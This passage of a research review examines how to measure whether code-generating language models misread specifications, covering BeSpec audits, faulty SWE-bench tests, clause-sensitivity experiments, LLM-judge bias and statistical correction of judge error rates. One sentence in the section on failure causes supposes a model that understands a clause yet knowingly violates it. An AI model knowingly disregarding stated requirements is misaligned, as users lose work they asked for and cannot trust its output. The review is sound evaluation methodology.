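| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 4.7% |

For GPT-5-mini, voting did almost as well as the whole BeSpec procedure, since the 4.7% difference amounts to fewer than two of the 40 problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that voting fails on the weaker models because their programs often share a misreading, which then wins the vote.

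A simpler reason may be that BeSpec eliminates any program that gets a public example wrong, while both voting methods, as Xu and colleagues describe them, ignored the correct outputs that come with the public inputs. The voting methods also compared the programs' outputs only on those inputs. A fairer comparison would first eliminate the same programs and then hold the vote on newly generated inputs.

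No experiment measures separately how much BeSpec gains from rewriting and how much from using behaviours to choose a program. Chen tested selection alone on easier problems, ranking ten of a model's programs with checks the same model had written. Pass@1 rose from 59.4% to 62.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 71.2% to 73.9% for Qwen3-32B. If selection also adds only a few points on harder problems, most of BeSpec's gain must come from elsewhere, but harder problems also leave more room for selection to improve results.

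### How often the predictions are wrong

Xu and colleagues audited BeSpec on the same 40 problems per model. Where possible, they tested the behaviours BeSpec had accepted as required against reference solutions or programs that passed every hidden test. They also compared the specifications, both before and after rewriting, with the original text.

| Model | Wrong behaviours accepted as required | Improvements to the specification | Wrong fixes |
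|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 88 | 18 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 23 of 104 (22.1%) | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8 of 83 (9.6%) | 21 | 6 |

These error rates are much lower than those for complete expected outputs, though the models and problems differ. GPT-5-mini's result is the most encouraging, with no errors in 88 cases, but its true error rate could still be about 3%.

Only one of the 12 runs with a wrong fix contained a required behaviour that the audit had found to be false. In the other 11, the model added a false rule or removed a correct one during diagnosis or rewriting. GLM-4.7-Flash had the most wrong predicted behaviours but fewer wrong fixes than Qwen3-Coder. Better predictions alone would therefore prevent few of the wrong fixes. Checking each rewritten clause against the user's text before generating new programs might prevent more.

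The audit also found that in 10 of 120 runs, every program shared the same misreading. Their agreement hid the error, but a public example exposed it in all 10 runs. A shared misreading that fits every example would be much harder to notice, so the true number may be higher. Xu and colleagues stress that BeSpec can work without examples, but they didn't test it that way.

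## Telling a misreading from other failures, and estimating how common it is

A program can break a requirement for several reasons, and misreading the specification is only one of them. Researchers can test for most of the others. Counting only the failures those tests don't explain gives a much better estimate of how common misreading is than counting every failed program.

| Other possible cause | How to test for it | Result that points to this cause |
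|---|---|---|
| The text is ambiguous | Have several programmers implement it independently | Their programs behave differently |
| The text never states the requirement | Look for the words that state or imply it | There are none |
| The model lacks the skill | Give it the same clause alone, as a small task | It still fails |
| The test is wrong or too strict | Run independently written correct programs on it | Some of them fail |
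| The output has the wrong format | Ignore the layout and compare the values | The values are correct |

A model can also understand a clause and knowingly violate it. Comparing the code with the model's explanation of the clause is only a first step towards detecting this.

These causes can overlap. Suppose a program for the k-largest task prints `[4, 9, 7]` where the test expects `4 9 7`. The test is too strict if the specification gave no layout, but the model may have misread that clause if the layout was clearly stated. The skill test is also imperfect, because a model may handle each clause alone but be unable to combine them in one program.

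### Tests that require what the text omits

Faulty tests are common even in benchmarks that people have checked. A SWE-bench task gives an agent a description of a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests grade the agent's change to the code (its patch). Programmers wrote these tests as part of the original fix, to confirm that it worked, so the tests may reject other valid fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that reviewers screened for this fault.

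For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they covered functions that the description didn't mention. One task was to show Python type hints in diagrams. Its tests imported a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a solution without a function of that name failed. The 138 tasks were unusually hard, but even if the other 362 were all sound, the faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

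In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated the share for the whole benchmark. They gave two LLM judges each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both judges answered no for 23% of the Verified tasks. One of these tasks is to fix a date-selection widget in Django that crashes when it receives a very large year. The tests require the fixed widget to return the exact string "0-0-0", but the description doesn't specify this value.

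Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. Of these, 61% now passed, so treating each failure as a sign of misreading could have been wrong in most cases. But looser tests also let bad patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case that the original test rightly covered. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches.

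SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more explicit instructions, has the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, counting those with weak tests or misleading descriptions as well as those with overly strict tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks and found that the main defect in 141 of them was a requirement in the tests that the instructions didn't state. In one task, two agents followed the instruction to use a folder's name and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`.

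Dan and colleagues repaired such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the text. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a program from the new text alone, and the repair was accepted only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is close to the ambiguity test in the table, although one engineer's success doesn't show that every competent reader would arrive at the intended reading.

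Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after the repairs and failed four. Even if it misread the instructions in all four, the tests would have detected misreading in fewer than 1% of the tasks. The weaker Haiku 5.5 failed 82 tasks.

That result favours Opus 5 somewhat, because Dan and colleagues had used its failures on the earlier version to find defective tasks, many of which they then repaired or removed. Tests can also miss a misreading. In one task the team discarded, the tests for a new cache checked only its error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Still, the result suggests that a strong agent with complete instructions rarely fails because it misunderstood them.

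### Guessing requirements that nobody stated

Some studies deliberately leave requirements out. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) removed one to three requirements from the description of each of 49 short HumanEval problems and used hidden tests to check for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five programs for each problem from the shortened text and one visible test. Of its programs, 94.3% passed the visible test. Of the programs that passed, an average of 54.5% per problem violated at least one removed requirement. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 92.7% and 63.5%.

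These are not rates of misreading, because neither model was given the requirements it broke. One description asked for a function that swaps the case of each letter in a string. It omitted the requirement to reverse any string without letters, which no reader could have guessed.

In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a program fragment is correct only relative to a set of acceptable ways to complete the fragment. The same idea applies to an incomplete specification. If a program satisfies one reasonable completion of the text, its author has not misread the text, even if the user had another completion in mind.

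Models also satisfy many requirements that nobody gave them. Another of Haing and colleagues' descriptions was of a program to find the prime factors of a number, with a hidden requirement to list them in ascending order. Every program from both models met this requirement, because the standard method of finding prime factors produces them in that order.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this more broadly, using 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). It tested three models on prompts that stated some of the requirements and left out the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones. None of the tasks involved writing code, so the percentages may not carry over to programs, but the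 results show that a model can meet a requirement by default, which can look the same as having read it carefully.

### Clause sensitivity

A simple way to allow for defaults is to delete a clause and see how much the programs change. The sensitivity of clause $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = P(\text{program satisfies } c \mid c \text{ stated}) - P(\text{program satisfies } c \mid c \text{ deleted})$$

Suppose 18 of 20 programs satisfy a clause when the specification states it, and 16 of 20 still do after the clause is deleted. The sensitivity is then only 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Most of the programs would have satisfied the clause anyway, so the 18 successes are weak evidence that the model read it.

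Nor does a low sensitivity show that the model ignored the clause. In this example, stating the clause cuts the number of failures from four to two, so it may have corrected half the programs that would otherwise have gone wrong. Twenty programs are also too few to tell. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

which is larger than the difference itself. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 reliably would take about 200 programs for each version of the text.

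The two rates together give more information than their difference alone. Here are four invented results for the clause "in the order in which they first appear".

| Correct with the clause | Correct without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The clause affects the code as intended |
| 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | The programs mostly comply by default |
| 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The model overlooks the clause or can't implement it |
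| 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 | The clause pushes the model towards the wrong behaviour |

The last row would be good evidence of a distorted reading, such as the word "order" prompting the model to sort. A result like the third row's can come from a model's default habits. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models told to use CSS Modules, which keep a web page's styling in a separate file, wrote the styling directly into the code. No way of writing the constraint was consistently better, so the study attributes the failure to the models' habits rather than the wording.

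In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity for code experimentally. Their models wrote DNS resolvers, programs that look up the network address for a name. An attacker may send a resolver a forged reply. One defence is for the resolver to randomly mix upper-case and lower-case letters in the name it asks about, then reject any reply with a different pattern.

When the researchers asked 14 models which checks a resolver needs, 13 named this one, so ignorance of the defence explains little of the original failure. All 42 resolvers that the models wrote lacked the check because the specification didn't mention it. When the researchers added the requirement, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%, which gives the clause a sensitivity of 0.66. The models' other security checks didn't change. The remaining 34% could include both misreadings and faulty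 code.

When Li, Huang and colleagues removed a stated rule from the specification, the programs also did worse on other checks. Researchers should therefore test every clause after each deletion, not just the deleted one. The text-mutation studies also found that the rest of the text may imply a deleted clause, in which case sensitivity will be low even if the model read the requirement perfectly.

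Memorisation causes a similar problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of Django. If a model has memorised a problem, deleting a clause from the description may have no effect.

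Reversing a clause avoids some of these difficulties. If a model always lists prime factors in ascending order, deleting "in ascending order" from the specification won't show whether the model uses the clause, but changing it to "in descending order" will. If the program still lists the factors in ascending order, the model has reproduced a habitual or memorized solution. The new clause must be as easy to implement as the original, or the test will again measure skill.

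### Classifying the failures that remain

Clause sensitivity describes many programs at once, so researchers usually use a human or an LLM judge to explain individual failures. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify every problem that BeSpec, Specine or SpecFix failed to solve. They gave the judge the original problem, the rewritten specification, the program and the failed tests. It labelled a specification "weak" if the rewrite still omitted or misstated something in the problem.

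| Method | Remaining failures | Weak specification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeSpec | 1,063 | 37 | 3.5% |
| SpecFix | 1,336 | 96 | 7.2% |
| Specine | 1,252 | 143 | 11.4% |

The judge classified most of BeSpec's other failures as "adherence" failures, in which the rewritten specification stated the right behaviour but the program didn't follow it. Xu and colleagues conclude that specifications are no longer the main obstacle and that further progress needs better implementations. This is plausible for contest problems, where many of the failures were crashes, time-outs and errors of logic.

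But the adherence class is broad enough to include misreadings. It covers programs that ignore a stated limit or condition and programs that compute the wrong thing. BeSpec's clause list is the model's own restatement of the task, so code that contradicts a correct list fits the narrow definition of an adherence failure. SpecFix and Specine mostly keep the user's wording and edit or extend it, so if a program written from that text computes the wrong thing, the model may have misread the user.

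The judge may also have overlooked some weak specifications. One of the researchers labelled 100 failures without seeing the judge's answers, and the two agreed on 80. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 (1 would be perfect). Both figures cover all the categories, including nine kinds of adherence failure, so they don't show how often the judge overlooked a weak specification. If it did so in just 5% of the 1,026 BeSpec failures that it put in other categories, the true number of weak specifications would be about 88 instead of 37. A judge that misread the problem in the same way as the program's author would be especially likely to approve a bad specification.

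BeSpec had 273 fewer failures than SpecFix, but only 59 fewer from weak specifications. Most of its advantage over SpecFix therefore seems to have another source, such as a better choice among candidate programs. Compared with Specine, BeSpec had 189 fewer failures, including 106 fewer from weak specifications.

These shares describe only the failures that remain after each method has repaired what it can, so they don't show how often models misread a problem at first. A method that corrected every misreading would leave a share of zero, no matter how many misreadings the model had made.

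### How the wording of a question biases a judge

A judge's verdict can depend heavily on what else the prompt asks for. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* tested this in 2025 by showing three models programs known to be correct. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval programs each model accepted.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
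|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 89% of the correct programs. The study suggests that asking for an explanation and a fix leads a model to assume the program is wrong. But on MBPP, Claude accepted more correct programs when it had to explain its verdict (66.1%, up from 56.9%), and Gemini's results changed little on any benchmark.

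A different kind of explanation helped. When the prompt told GPT-4o to summarise what the task required, summarise what the code did, and then compare the two, it accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs. This procedure resembles Specine's lifting step. But the experiment contained no incorrect programs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. A matching test on faulty code is needed to tell whether the new prompt made GPT-4o more accurate or just more lenient.

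Newer judges do better on clear cases. Aggarwal and Hu tested their judges on tasks that earlier audits or results had marked as fair or unfair. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 94% but wrongly flagged 18%. A researcher using only one judge would therefore get a very different count of unfair tasks depending on which one they chose.

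### Correcting the count

Even a fairly accurate judge can make misreading look much more common than it is. Suppose a model has misread 50 of 1,000 clauses, or 5%. The judge detects 80% of the misreadings (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the clauses the model read correctly (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 40 misread clauses and 95 correctly read ones, and counting all 135 as misreadings would give a rate of 13.5%.

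| | Clauses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | 50 | 40 |
| Read correctly | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

The judge reports a rate of 13.5%, nearly three times the true one, and only 40 of its 135 flags are right. Better tests of the individual flags would help to identify those 40, but the overall rate can be corrected without them. If $\pi$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of clauses flagged is

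$$p = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for LLM judges and estimating the two error rates from human-labelled cases.

The correction depends on how accurate those estimates are. If the false-alarm rate was really 10% but the researchers believed it was 8%, they would calculate a misreading rate of 7.6%. If they believed it was 12%, they would calculate 2.2%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 clauses that humans have confirmed the model read correctly, far more than the 100 failures in BeSpec's check.

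*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when a judge flags good and bad cases at similar rates, because the denominator is then small. It also warns that applying one set of error rates to several models assumes the judge behaves the same way with each. That assumption is doubtful for misreadings, because a judge may miss the same things as one model but not another. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues from tests of customer-service agents that when a judge with low sensitivity finds nothing, the result provides almost no information about the true rate.

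Aggarwal and Hu's figures allow a real correction, although for unfair tests and not for misreadings. Their judges together flagged 23.4% of SWE-bench Verified, with a sensitivity of 89.3% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%:

$$\pi = \frac{0.234 - 0.043}{0.893 - 0.043} \approx 0.225$$

The correction barely changes the result because the false-alarm rate is low. But that rate comes from only 94 fair tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 10%. Over that range, the corrected share of unfair tasks falls from about 25% to 17%.

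For SWE-Bench Pro, the judges flagged 35.3% of tasks but detected only 78% of the known unfair ones. With the same false-alarm rate, the corrected share of unfair tasks would be 42%. Pro had no known fair tasks to check that rate against. If the rate were 18%, the share would be 29%. The labelled tasks in both benchmarks were clear-cut, so the judges probably make more mistakes on the rest.

The papers on Specine, REA-Coder and BeSpec don't report a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate for detecting misreadings, so nobody can apply this correction to their results. Specine's trigger would be particularly hard to correct because it depends on generated tests whose expected outputs are often wrong.

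### One model, two starting scores

How researchers run a model can change its score by as much as the effect they are trying to measure. Li and colleagues, who developed REA-Coder, tested Qwen3-Coder-30B with only a plain prompt, and so did Xu and colleagues. The table gives their Pass@1 percentages.

| Benchmark | REA-Coder study | BeSpec study |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 16.0 | 35.0 |
| xCodeEval | 9.7 | 28.0 |
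| CodeContests, original tests | 17.0 | 5.5 |
| CodeContests, larger test set | 15.2 | 5.5 |

Temperature seems unlikely to explain the difference in scores. Li and colleagues generated code at temperature zero and averaged three runs, while Xu and colleagues used 0.8. The higher temperature would have had to double or triple the scores on APPS and xCodeEval while cutting those on CodeContests by two thirds.

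The choice of problems can't fully explain the gaps either. Both teams took 300 problems from APPS and 300 from xCodeEval, possibly different ones. But chance differences between two such samples would normally stay within about 7 points, and the gaps are 18 and 19 points. For CodeContests, both teams used all 165 test problems, yet one found that the model solved 28 and the other found that it solved 9.

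The prompt and the handling of the output can also cause failures. A contest program normally has to read from standard input and print its answer. If the prompt doesn't make this clear, a model may write a function that never runs, and the program will fail every test even if the function solves the problem. The same happens if the evaluator fails to separate the code from the text around it.

Such a fault may have affected Xu and colleagues' results. They also report the average share of private tests that each method's programs passed, so we can calculate the average for the failed programs alone. On the original CodeContests tests, failed programs from the plain prompt passed only about 3% of the tests on average, while those from a structured reasoning prompt passed about 11%. A program based on a misreading of one clause usually gets some answers right, so many of the plain-prompt programs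 may have crashed or had the wrong format. But misreading a problem's central rule could also make a program fail nearly every test, so we would have to examine the programs to tell which happened.

Li and colleagues report a 210% relative gain on APPS from questioning Qwen3-Coder first, but the gain would be 42% if measured from the starting score in the BeSpec study. On the original CodeContests tests, the same change of baseline would raise the gain from 36% to more than 300%. Part of any such gain may come from a longer prompt that happens to fix the output format without changing how the model understands the problem.

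### A study that would isolate misreading

A study could combine these controls, at a cost. It would need tasks that are new, so that models can't have memorised them, and easy enough that skill is rarely the problem. Each task would have several independent clauses, including some that go against programmers' usual habits. The study could then proceed as follows:

1. At least three programmers implement each specification from the text alone. The researchers drop any clause on which the programs differ.
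2. The researchers write a separate check for each clause. Every programmer's solution must pass it, and a program altered to break only that clause must fail. The checks ignore layout unless layout is the clause in question.
3. The model implements each clause alone, then the full task with that clause in several equivalent wordings. If it never succeeds, the researchers record a lack of skill.
4. The model writes about 200 programs from each of four versions of the specification: the original, one without the clause, one with the clause reversed, and one that rewords the clause without changing its meaning. The prompt, temperature and evaluator stay the same throughout.
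5. In separate runs, the model doesn't write code. It restates the clause and predicts the output for inputs on which the likely readings differ.
6. Human reviewers label a random sample of clauses, both flagged and unflagged, for each model. The researchers use these labels to correct the overall rate and calculate its margin of error.

The fifth step separates misreadings from adherence failures. If the model usually predicts descending order for the k-largest task and its programs also sort that way, it has probably misread the clause. If its predictions are right and its programs are wrong, the failure is in writing the code. The predictions and programs have to come from separate runs because restating a task can change the program that follows. The comparison therefore applies to rates, not to individual programs. Probes can't yet replace this step, since they may detect information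 that the model doesn't use.

The rewording in the fourth step shows how much results change when the meaning stays the same. If rewording the clause changes as many programs as deleting it does, the deletion provides little evidence about how the model reads the clause.

Such a study would measure misreading only on tasks the model can solve under some wording. When a model can't solve a problem however it is worded, its failed programs are weak evidence of how it read the text, leaving only the predictions and restatements to go on.
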